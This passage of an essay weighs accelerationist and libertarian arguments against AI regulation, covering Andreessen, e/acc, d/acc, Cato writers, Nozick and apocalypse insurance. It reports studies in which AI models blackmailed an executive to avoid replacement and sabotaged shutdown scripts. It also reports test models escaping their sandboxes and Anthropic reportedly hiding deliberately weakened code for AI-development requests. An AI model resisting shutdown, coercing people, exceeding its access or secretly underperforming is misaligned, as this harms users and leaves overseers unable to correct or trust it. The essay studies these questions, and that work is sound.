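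Here Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature and k is a constant of nature. For a ball that loses 2 joules at room temperature, the exponent Q/kT is about 5 × 10²⁰, so the ball will never return.

The physicist Jeremy England and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to systems that get a steady supply of energy from an outside source, such as a dish of chemicals under a lamp. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), they argued that such systems tend to pass through organised states that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that particular source and releasing it. England calls this dissipative adaptation, and it does not require anything to reproduce.

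Jezos and bayeslord argue that the universe favours whatever captures more useful energy and uses it up. In their view, living things do this, intelligence helps them do it, and companies and markets are organisms that do it on a larger scale. They conclude that accelerationists should help the process along, which they describe as following the "will of the universe".

The formula does not support this, because it compares a process only with its own reverse. A growing civilisation and a stagnant one are two different paths from the same starting point. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains that a path that absorbs a lot of energy is not necessarily more likely than another, and says dissipative adaptation is still somewhat controversial for this reason.

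The amount of energy released is only one of four terms that England's full theory uses to compare outcomes. The others are how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily it could reverse, and how consistent the release of energy is. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that accepts England's mathematics, shows how little this reveals about life. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much sunlight in total, and it returns that energy to space without any life. The theory also assumes an outside supply of energy, but as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has none.

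Even a correct prediction about what nature favours would not show that it is good. For most of history a large share of infants died of natural causes, and people were right to try to prevent it. Growth would need no movement to promote it if it were inevitable, and if people can prevent it, they still have to decide whether they should. The argument also offers no reassurance about human survival, because an AI that exterminated humanity and covered the planet with power stations would use up energy at least as fast as a thriving human civilisation.

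The political argument in the *Notes* is stronger than the physics and doesn't depend on it. Jezos and bayeslord argue that planners rely on crude models of a chaotic society, that information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection improves a population faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, a society learns faster if many people try different things, and a regulator who imposes one method prevents that. Economists make similar arguments against central planning. But selection works because failures disappear while others survive, so a society can't learn this way from a failure that kills everyone.

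### A tool without goals of its own

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argues that animals evolved a drive to survive because those without one died out, whereas AI is computer code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI doesn't want anything because it isn't alive, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He adds that people who predict catastrophe can't say what observation would prove them wrong.

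Andreessen is right that AI systems did not evolve in competition for food and mates, but a system can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program feels nothing, yet it defends its queen because losing the queen makes winning harder. Instrumental convergence applies the same reasoning to self-preservation. Some investors were also unconvinced. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from the newsletter of the venture firm Point Nine, nominates Andreessen's sentence for a prize for fitting the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, points out that Andreessen promises "infinitely compassionate" AI tutors and then insists that AI is only code. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he is objecting to Andreessen's reasoning rather than his conclusion.

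Since 2025 researchers have been able to test the claim on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software. In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies with access to email. In one scenario the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials. The same year, the research group Palisade warned models that their computer would shut down before they had finished a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

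These were artificial situations, and Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The o3 result may also reflect training that rewarded finishing tasks rather than a wish to continue existing. That explanation doesn't support Andreessen's argument, because instrumental convergence predicts that a system will resist shutdown in order to finish its task. The experiments show that software can act against its operators' wishes without being alive, and they meet his demand for a testable hypothesis. They don't show that these models had lasting ambitions or could have taken over anything.

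By 2026 agents were more capable but not always easier to direct. Latent Space's *Open Models, Model Labs vs Agent Labs, and What's Untrainable* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first overall in a public comparison of agents that June, with an especially large lead in completing tasks, but was weaker in steerability, roughly how well users can redirect it. The same month, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached human-level general intelligence about three months earlier, as Hale reports in *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026). That claim makes AI much harder to compare to a toaster, because it describes a machine that matches people at most mental work.

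### The lives lost to delay

In the manifesto, Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". "Murder" is an exaggeration, since people don't usually use the word for failing to invent a cure. But he is right that if AI will eventually prevent many deaths from disease and accidents, people who die during a delay lose their chance of being saved. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) objected that the lives AI might end should count too.

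A rough calculation can compare the lives lost to a delay with the lives saved by a lower risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. A one-year delay postpones every later advance by a year, so it loses about as many lives as mature AI would save in a year. The expected number of lives it saves is the reduction in the chance of extinction multiplied by 8 billion. The table gives the reduction, in percentage points, at which the two numbers are equal.

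| Length of delay | AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Ten years | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Fifty years | 3.75 | 37.5 |

If someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects a six-month pause to remove a tenth of it, the pause would avoid 80 million expected deaths and cause at most 30 million, even if AI would otherwise have abolished death. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could not justify the same pause on the assumptions of the right-hand column, because removing the entire risk would avoid only 8 million expected deaths. The calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also values future generations should accept much longer delays for the same reduction in risk.

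The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, and a pause that researchers don't use to make AI safer may not reduce it at all. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues to people who care mainly about catastrophe that the most likely versions of a pause would set safety back. But the table overstates the harm most proposals would do. Under the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause, for example, hospitals could have kept using existing systems. 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, because most of his critics like technology in general.

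Accelerationists make a good point in reply: temporary restrictions often last. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. The principle holds that people should show a new technology is safe before using it. If a six-month pause would probably grow into a fifty-year ban, the bottom row of the table is the relevant one. Supporters of a pause therefore also need to explain how it would end.

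### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also questions the motives of people who warn about AI, using an analogy that the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they sincerely believed that drinking was harmful, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegal alcohol at a higher price. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly fear extinction from AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who want regulations that new competitors can't afford. He expects the bootleggers to win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. Reformers hoped it would end the dominance of banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

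The law may not have caused the banks' growth, but established companies do often shape regulations to suit themselves, and the theory gives a good reason to examine who would gain from an AI law. It can't show whether the danger is real. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but alcohol was still harmful. Andreessen accepts that the Baptists may be right, but he suspects that those paid by universities or charities to study AI risk are also bootleggers. Jacobs replies that one of Andreessen's examples is a group of Stanford researchers who found many benefits in AI as well as some dangers, and that Andreessen grows richer if AI succeeds. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance, with sincere libertarians as the Baptists and investors as the bootleggers.

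Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 gave the theory some support. The release notes for its new models disclosed measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Users would not see when these measures were active, and Evans (2026) warned that Claude might deliberately give them poor code without telling them. Latent Space lists many critics, including Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Some of the others objected mainly to the secrecy and would have accepted an open refusal. At the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger public oversight of advanced AI, and the company proposed giving the government a role in blocking unsafe releases.

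A company that secretly hinders rivals while asking for tighter rules looks very much like a bootlegger. Techdirt quotes a report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt restrictions that secured the two labs' lead. Those executives had their own interests, since several of their companies release open models or sell hardware to people who use them. The federal order that followed within days also hurt Anthropic, and a company that wanted regulation only for profit would hardly have chosen that. Anthropic's motives may well have been mixed, but whatever they were, they are poor evidence about the size of the risk.

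### The race with China

Andreessen thinks the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad. He therefore wants American companies, scientists and government to work together towards "absolute global dominance", and borrows his strategy from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." In a conversation that Podfriend summarises, Casado and Anjney Midha, two other partners at the firm, name China's rapid progress among the reasons American policymakers moved from talk of pausing AI to talk of winning a race.

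The argument depends on the earlier claim that AI is a controllable tool. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, the first country to build one does not win. Someone who thinks that loss of control is possible but not certain has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of Chinese dominance. Suppose that if the United States slowed down alone, the chance of extinction would fall by 5 percentage points, because American laboratories would take fewer risks, but the chance of Chinese dominance would rise by 40. The United States should then slow down only if Chinese dominance would be less than an eighth as bad as extinction. If an agreement with China reduced the 40 points to 10, it should slow down if Chinese dominance would be less than half as bad. The numbers are invented, but they show why the possibility of an agreement that each side can verify matters so much.

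Andreessen's strategy also conflicts with his wish to remove all regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which anyone can download, including the Chinese government. By 2026, however, the most capable open models all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026). It also reported that one cybersecurity research firm considered one of these models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, equal to Anthropic's Mythos. If that one firm is even roughly right, three years of fast American development had not secured a large lead.

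Accelerationists can reply that restrictions make matters worse. David Friedberg, the founder of an agricultural genetics company, said in June 2026 that his researchers had lost access to Fable for legitimate gene-editing work. According to The Monexus (2026), he complained that such limits were pushing American companies towards Chinese open models, which were better than the American ones. If a rule covers only American products, customers may switch to Chinese ones. This is a reason to restrict dangerous uses whatever the model's origin, but a government can do little about a model people have already downloaded.

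### Many competing AIs or a few

Accelerationists expect competition to provide safety as well as growth. If thousands of companies and individuals have powerful AI, none of them can easily dominate the rest, and people can use good systems to defend themselves against bad ones. If only a few companies or a government have it, everyone depends on their honesty and competence. In June, for example, first a company and then a government cut people off from models they were using. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that both had shown they could control access to AI, and that businesses and other countries were hurrying to secure AI that nobody else could switch off.

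But more developers means more chances for one of them to make a fatal mistake. Suppose each developer of very advanced AI has an independent 1% chance of losing control of a system. With five developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With a hundred, it is 63%. Whether this leads to disaster depends on whether the remaining systems can contain the one that escapes. Defenders may manage this in computer security, where they can repair flaws before attackers use them. This would be much harder with an engineered virus, which could spread around the world before anyone produced a vaccine. AIs trained in similar ways might also share the same defect, and could then hardly be relied on to restrain one another.

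Accelerationists also doubt that governments could limit the number of powerful AIs. Andreessen calls AI "math and code" and thinks that stopping its spread would take a world government that monitors every computer. In the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), Horowitz recalls telling a Biden official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. This argument is strong for models that are already public, because anyone can copy them cheaply, but weaker for models that don't exist yet. Training the most advanced systems requires huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find far more easily than a file on a laptop.

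### What accelerationists think about extinction

Andreessen denies that AI will take over, but he agrees that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would counter them with existing laws and AI-assisted defence. His manifesto is firmly pro-human. He writes that machines work for people, that people remain their masters, and that the world could support 50 billion of us. Someone who holds this view could change their mind about slowing AI if they saw convincing evidence that people were losing control of it.

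Others accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for progress. They may point out that earlier generations also lost the world they knew, and that the descendants of those generations are glad to have modern medicine and cheap food. This comparison assumes that people alive today will also have descendants. People who hold this view may already believe the warnings, so further evidence of danger matters less to them than evidence about the benefits of AI and what would be lost by waiting.

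In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord express a third attitude. They declare no particular loyalty to biological life, and Verdon is among those who identify there as "post-humanists". They believe that intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They do not call for anyone's death. They also say we need not fear a future of intelligent but unconscious machines, because conscious machines would outcompete such "zombies". They offer no evidence for this, and an unconscious machine might compete perfectly well. Even if the machines were conscious and happy, that would not give their makers the right to replace people who had never agreed to it.

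### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes steering technological development without slowing it down, an approach he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. It favours technologies that make it easier for people to protect themselves than to attack others, and that don't give control to a central authority. The *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, lists defence against biological threats, secure cryptography, better ways for the public to establish what is true, decentralised AI and infrastructure that can withstand physical shocks.

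Buterin and Verdon debated on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both dislike concentrated power. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin compared a single company or state controlling the most advanced AI to a nuclear monopoly, while Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Buterin's d/acc as also trying to prevent a loss of control over AI, a danger that Verdon's argument for competition does not address.

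Andreessen also wants to use AI for cyberdefence and protection against disease, but he wants everything else to advance at full speed too. Buterin thinks the order matters, because a vaccine platform or secure operating system has to be ready before the attack it is meant to stop. Verdon's doubts about planners apply to Buterin's approach, since someone has to decide which technologies are defensive, and a tool that finds software flaws is as useful to a thief as to a defender. But funding a defence is a much smaller use of power than banning a rival technology, and a mistaken subsidy wastes money without stopping anyone's work.

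Defences are least certain to work against an AI that is better than people at planning and persuasion. Secure software would limit what such a system could seize, but it wouldn't stop the system from persuading someone to help it. Buterin seems to accept that defence may not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Verdon wants to let the market adapt by itself, so the two kinds of accelerationist disagree about whether anyone should be able to slow AI down.

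## Libertarian arguments against government control of AI, and for it

The emergency power that Buterin suggested would probably belong to governments, and libertarians want governments to have less power. Much of their writing about AI comes from three American organisations: the Cato Institute, the magazine Reason and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation. Some of their writers deny that AI could kill everyone. Others accept that it might, but argue that government control would fail or create a worse danger. A smaller group starts from the same belief in individual rights and concludes that nobody may expose the rest of humanity to a serious risk of death. Nearly all of these people argue about policy for a living, so ordinary libertarians may think differently.

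### Doubts about the danger

According to Reason, Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over fears that the company's product could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that it had a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Huddleston (2026) took the opposite side in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, written for Cato on 14 September. She thinks people have found better ways to deal with such concerns, which balance the risks while letting technology progress. But a 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, so someone can accept Hubinger's figure and still agree that the world is not about to end.

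Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, rejects the case for existential risk itself. He reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for Reason. The commentary site This Is Common Sense quotes his main objection, which is that the book defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. This definition merges understanding with acting and so assumes the book's conclusion. A weather model, for example, can forecast a hurricane but cannot move it. Chilson's distinction is a good reply to the claim that every very intelligent machine must be dangerous, whatever its design. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because companies connect them to email and other software so that they can act.

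Matthew Petti, who wrote the Reason article, doubts that AI poses an existential risk but doesn't deny it. He asks whether AI could beat people at all kinds of tasks, whether a system that improves itself would run out of control, whether a machine smarter than people would stay fixed on a destructive goal, and whether intelligence alone would overcome human will and economic forces. These are reasonable questions, but doubting each step doesn't reduce the overall probability to zero. If each of the four has an even chance and they are independent, the probability that all four happen is still about 6%. Petti also attributes the fear to an almost religious belief that AI laboratories share with their critics. That may help explain why the fear spread, but it doesn't show that the fear is wrong.

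### Existing law and sudden alarm

The Cato Institute usually advises relying on laws that apply to everyone. Laws against fraud and discrimination forbid the conduct whatever tool the offender uses, so they don't go out of date when the tool changes. A general Cato explainer gives the example of judges who punished lawyers for filing documents with AI-generated errors. It also quotes Rohit Chopra, then head of the federal consumer finance regulator, who said in 2023 that there was no AI exemption to the laws on the books. Cato admits that some older laws fit AI badly, and suggests "sandboxes", in which regulators suspend certain rules for a limited time to test whether they are still needed.

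The explanation doesn't discuss extinction, and most general laws deal with harm only after it happens. One exception is reckless endangerment. In many American states, prosecutors can charge people with this offence for creating a serious risk of death even if nobody gets hurt, such as by firing a rifle towards a crowd and missing. A libertarian who prefers technology-neutral rules could in principle apply the same standard to an AI laboratory, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the risk, which experts disagree about.

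Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, recommends "iterative governance" that respects rights and resists both doom and euphoria. Legislators would make modest changes and correct them as they learn. This approach suits problems such as biased hiring software, where rejected applicants can complain and a court can compensate them. But officials must learn faster than the technology changes, and they may not if AI advances every few months.

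Other writers at Cato worry about the public mood. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Schlott (2026) is suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate" about an issue. Libertarians have good examples of bad laws that followed a panic. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the terrorists were a real danger. Sudden alarm is therefore a reason to read a bill carefully, and is weak evidence about whether the threat exists.

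In November, Schlott argued from history in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026) that technology makes lives better. The record supports her on many subjects. For example, people have repeatedly feared that machines would leave no work for anyone, and new jobs have appeared. But the record is nearly worthless as evidence about extinction, because no historian could have survived to describe a technology that killed everyone. People would find a long run of good outcomes whether such technologies were impossible or merely hadn't arrived yet.

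### Accidents during testing

In the summer of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to demand a pause in AI development. He cited accidents in which models had escaped control during tests, and a Stanford team's use of AI to help create new viruses. Londoño (2026) replied for Cato in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. He agrees that people should take a loss of control seriously, but he objects to a pause as the remedy.

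Testers at Anthropic and Meta had given models internet access by mistake, and Anthropic's model treated real systems as part of the exercise. Londoño blames human error. OpenAI's accident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, was a stronger case because the model appears to have carried out a more complex attack than its testers intended, using weaknesses they had thought it could not reach. Londoño compares it to the monkey's paw, a charm in an old horror story that grants wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. He concludes that laboratories should build better test environments. The viruses infect bacteria, and the researchers found that they quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. Londoño therefore counts them as a medical advance that a pause would have prevented.

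The monkey's paw is an awkward comparison for someone who opposes a pause, because researchers who expect a catastrophe mostly fear a system that pursues its instructions in a way nobody foresaw, rather than one that hates people. Human error isn't reassuring either, since people will also run the tests of more capable models.

Londoño makes a stronger point about defence against hackers. Attackers can make up for a weaker model by using more people, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead, and a pause would let attackers catch up. But defenders would keep their existing models during a pause on training new ones. They could spend the time repairing the flaws those models find, and would benefit if they can repair flaws faster than attackers discover new ones. In the Washington Examiner, Londoño also warned that if the Trump administration abandoned light regulation now, it would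 probably impose harsher rules when more powerful models arrived. Harsher rules would be a mistake only if the danger did not grow with the models' power.

### Rules that concentrate power

Petti's main argument against safety rules is that they would leave the technology with "an unaccountable monopoly" and deprive the public of both an understanding of AI and the tools to defend against its misuse. This argument doesn't depend on his doubts about extinction. He is alarmed even by the happier of the two endings in *AI 2027*, a scenario written by several people from the AI safety movement. In that ending, the president takes control of all the American laboratories, the United States forces China to put its advanced computers under international control, and a benevolent AI runs a world government. *AI 2027* does not offer this as a plan, but the ending illustrates how much power controlling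 AI successfully might require.

Smaller rules can also favour large companies. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World’s Next Tech Revolution* objects to rules based on a model's size or computing power because, as Andreessen and Horowitz also argued, newcomers can least afford to comply. Whether such a rule hurts newcomers depends on how legislators draft it. If it covers only companies that spend over $1 billion on training a model, a newcomer who trains one for $50 million pays nothing to comply and gains an advantage over larger rivals. The rule becomes a barrier once the newcomer wants to grow past that threshold, but safety tests may add little to the billion dollars it would then need for computing.

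Petti's argument is therefore strong against licensing and state ownership but weak against disclosure, which would help the public understand AI. Companies have their own reasons to lobby for barriers to entry, as the theory of Baptists and bootleggers predicts. But even without strict rules, AI development is already concentrated because so few companies can afford it.

The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* compares government control of AI to the regulation of broadcasting and nuclear technology. Federal licensing of radio frequencies left American broadcasting to three large networks for decades, until cable television grew outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Governments regulated nuclear weapons successfully for three-quarters of a century, while fear stalled the nuclear power industry. The nuclear comparison helps both sides, because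 it implies that states can control the deadliest use of a technology. A libertarian could accept government control of nuclear weapons but oppose it for nuclear power. That division is harder to make with AI, because the same model may help a biologist design a medicine and someone else design a weapon.

### Small chances of enormous harm

In the 2023 paper *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute offers a method for deciding when control makes sense. He borrows three questions that the institute's founder, Fred Smith, asked about climate change in the 1990s: whether the problem is real, how bad it would be, and whether policy could solve it at an acceptable cost. He then compares two strategies. Prevention relies on rules imposed from above, such as bans and licences, while resilience relies on markets to make society rich enough to cope with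 whatever happens.

Broughel lists eight scenarios, which differ in whether human-level AI is possible, how dangerous it is and what it would cost to prevent the harm. Resilience is the better choice in four of them and either strategy might be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But the count depends on how he divides up the possibilities. If he merged the cases where danger is cheap to prevent with those where it is expensive, resilience would be better in four scenarios out of six. The scenarios are also not equally likely. In one of the four that favour resilience, human-level AI is impossible, an assumption that was easier to defend in 2023 than in 2026, when even Andreessen believed that it had arrived.

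Broughel's best-known objection is that warnings of extinction can work like Pascal's mugging, a problem described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet, which contains $100, and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. If you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion, he need only promise more than $100 trillion for handing over the wallet to have a positive expected value. Similarly, he thinks, almost any sacrifice can seem justified to avoid even a remote chance of losing everything. Broughel wants advocates instead to show with evidence that the problem exists and that their remedy would work.

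This is a good reply to anyone who multiplies a one-in-a-billion risk by trillions of future lives, but not to Hubinger, who puts the risk at 10%. Few people would board an aircraft with even a 1% chance of crashing, and nobody would say they had fallen for Pascal's mugging. Broughel himself writes that the strictest government oversight can make sense for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. He does not deny the risk from AI, but argues that advocates have not proved their case.

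Evidence of extinction risk has to come from earlier events, because after an extinction it would be too late to act. Broughel expects early signs of trouble before any apocalypse and prefers to wait unless they appear. The accidents of 2026 might be such signs, or they might be ordinary failures, as Londoño believes. Waiting is a workable policy only if people agree beforehand on what evidence would justify acting.

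He also warns that prevention can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. A ban might stop the careful developers and leave AI development to criminals or to a state such as North Korea. This concern matters less if those groups could not build the most advanced systems themselves and would mostly steal and copy other people's, because a pause in the leading countries would then slow them down too.

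### The fear of a world state

Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, made his objection in religious terms. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he discussed the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. He said this figure would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising peace and safety. Frightened people would then accept a world government that halts science. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

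Thiel does not deny that technology could destroy humanity, and he was an early donor to Yudkowsky's research institute. He thinks people worry about catastrophe and neglect the danger of permanent tyranny. The argument does not depend on his theology. To enforce a worldwide halt, some authority would have to know what happens in every large data centre. If that authority became a world government and turned oppressive, its subjects would have no foreign country to flee to. Broughel makes a secular version of this argument, describing a global totalitarian regime as itself a form of existential threat.

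However, countries have often restricted weapons by treaty without creating a common government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but can't govern the countries that own them. Broughel calls its record mixed because Iran and North Korea remain problems. If so, the agency has too little power, which is the opposite of what Thiel fears. An AI treaty might need more intrusive inspections, but inspectors who count chips would still have far less power than a world government.

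Thiel's argument also leaves out the risk that unrestrained development could produce the same tyranny. A government or company that gained control of AI far superior to everyone else's might rule the world without any treaty. Someone who fears a world state above all therefore has reason to oppose both a global authority over AI and a race that could give a single winner that power.

### Nozick on risk and consent

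Libertarians who favour control generally start from consent. Their most useful philosophical source is *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which Robert Nozick defends a state limited to protecting people from force, theft and fraud. He pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without permission. He sees two difficulties with letting people cross it anyway and pay compensation afterwards. The first is that if anyone could commit an assault for a price, people would live in fear, including many who were never attacked and so received nothing. The second is that victims who are killed cannot be compensated.

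Risk is a harder case, because people who impose it may never harm anyone. A rule has to separate risks as serious as aiming a gun at someone from those as slight as releasing a drifting speck of pollution. Nozick considers forbidding acts whose expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, exceeds some threshold. But stealing someone's pin violates their rights even though the harm is trivial, and a threshold low enough to forbid the theft would also forbid most ordinary activities. He concedes that the natural-rights tradition gives little help in choosing a threshold.

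A 1% chance of extinction within a decade would give each person about a one in 1,000 chance of dying from AI in a given year. That is roughly eight times an American's annual chance of dying on the roads, which is about one in 8,500. Drivers also impose risks on one another and share the benefits of driving, whereas a few AI developers would impose this risk on billions of people who can't impose a similar risk on them.

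Nozick also argues that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they stop. His example is an epileptic who might have a seizure at the wheel. Driving is a normal and important part of most people's lives, so those who forbid him to drive must compensate him for the disadvantage. Nozick excludes playing Russian roulette with other people and using an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because neither is a normal part of most people's lives. Training the most advanced AI looks more like the manufacturing process, so a government that stopped it might owe the developers nothing. Ordinary users who lost AI tools they relied on would have a better claim to compensation.

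The right to stop dangerous conduct is also central to Nozick's justification of the state. He imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency becomes dominant and forbids outsiders from using unreliable methods to enforce justice against its clients, because they might punish the innocent. It compensates the outsiders by protecting them too, which makes it a minimal state. A libertarian who accepts this reasoning can't object to government control of AI simply because no one has been harmed yet, but can still argue that the risk is too small to justify control or that the state would misuse its power.

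### Apocalypse insurance

Some AI safety advocates have turned the argument from consent into a market rule called apocalypse insurance. Ordinary liability insurance lets people take risks they could not afford alone. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage. If each pays $100,000 into a common fund, the fund will hold $10 million, which equals the victims' expected losses. Insurers can also examine the companies and charge careless ones more, which gives companies a reason to take care.

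Liability insurance doesn't work for extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay. It could sell the policy for almost nothing, so the developer would have no incentive to be careful. Under apocalypse insurance, the developer instead pays everyone at risk in advance, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The payment buys permission to endanger people, and it falls as the developer makes its systems safer.

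A system with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected death toll of 80 million. At $1 million a life, its developer would owe $80 trillion, or $10,000 for each person on Earth. No company could pay this, since it is roughly two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. The $1 million figure is also low by rich-country standards. American regulators value a life at about $13 million when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost, and at that value the developer would owe more than $1,000 trillion.

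Experts disagree too widely to set the probability, and betting markets fail for the same reason as ordinary insurance. But the bill is so large that a precise probability may not matter. A company worth $1 trillion, about the value investors put on Anthropic in mid-2026, would have to hand over everything it owns to cover a risk of one in 8,000, so it could not pay the bill for any higher estimate. Even if a regulator is 90% confident that the risk is zero and gives only 10% credence to a risk of 1%, the average is 0.1% and the bill is $8 trillion.

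A developer could object that the calculation includes the danger but not the benefits. If AI is likely to cure diseases and make everyone richer, many people might accept a 1% risk for much less than $10,000, or for nothing. The developer could also pay with shares in its future profits. These are fair points about the price, but they don't give the developer authority to decide for everyone that the bargain is good, and some people would refuse any price. If each of 8 billion people has a veto, one refusal stops the project. If a public body accepts the money for them, it replaces their consent with its own judgement, which libertarians usually object to.

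Enforcement raises a similar problem. In theory, private parties could refuse to trade with any developer who had not paid. Supporters of apocalypse insurance doubt that anyone could organise this, and some of them therefore want governments to stop AI development as a last resort. A government would have a reason to exaggerate the risk if it collected the money, and to understate it if it wanted its own companies to win a race. A developer could also move to a country that charged nothing. Preventing this would require an international agreement, and Thiel's objection would apply to that agreement.

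At today's valuations, requiring apocalypse insurance would amount to banning any system that carries a substantial risk. The argument for requiring it is still a response to the claim that libertarian principles forbid such a ban. A polluter who can't pay for the damage has no libertarian right to keep polluting, and the same reasoning applies to a developer who can't pay for the risk.

Robin Hanson, a libertarian-leaning economist at George Mason University, proposed a more practical form of liability in 2023, although he thinks a sudden AI takeover very unlikely. Courts would impose extra damages for smaller accidents that resemble the beginning of one:

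damages = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above zero and F above one. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident, such as a system that improved itself, deceived people or fought its owners for control. If H and M are each $10 million and F is 2, a developer pays $20 million for an accident with no warning signs and $640 million for one with five. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible should expect few companies to pay the larger sums. The rule's weakness is that it depends on survivable accidents, so it gives little protection if humanity does not survive the first serious one.

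### Dean Ball's middle position

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, belongs to neither camp. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he describes himself as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, and also as a conservative. He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses and bans. He is sceptical of existential risk, though he admits he can't prove a negative. His one exception is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to do enormous damage, for example by attacking hospitals, banks and power plants.

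Ball's reasons for wanting the state to manage this danger include the severity of catastrophes and the state's basic duty to defend the country. He also argues that companies have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. His example is a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, the expected damage is $50 billion, but Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, has an expected loss of at most $8 billion. The company would save money by rejecting a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, although society as a whole would be $30 billion worse off. The calculation is the same whether a criminal or an uncontrolled AI does the damage, so Ball's economic argument also covers loss of control, though he applies it to misuse.

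Fourth, Ball expects national security officials to intervene as soon as they understand what advanced AI can do, and fears that they will try to keep it for themselves. He accuses most libertarians who share this fear of denying the catastrophic risks. This may be solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the remedy. He thinks denial will delay intervention only briefly at best, so sceptics of state power should admit the danger and help define the state's role narrowly before officials define it themselves.

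He therefore wants private institutions to stand between the government and the AI labs. In support, he quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution. Cowen wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that improve safety somewhat and give governments some control, but not too much.

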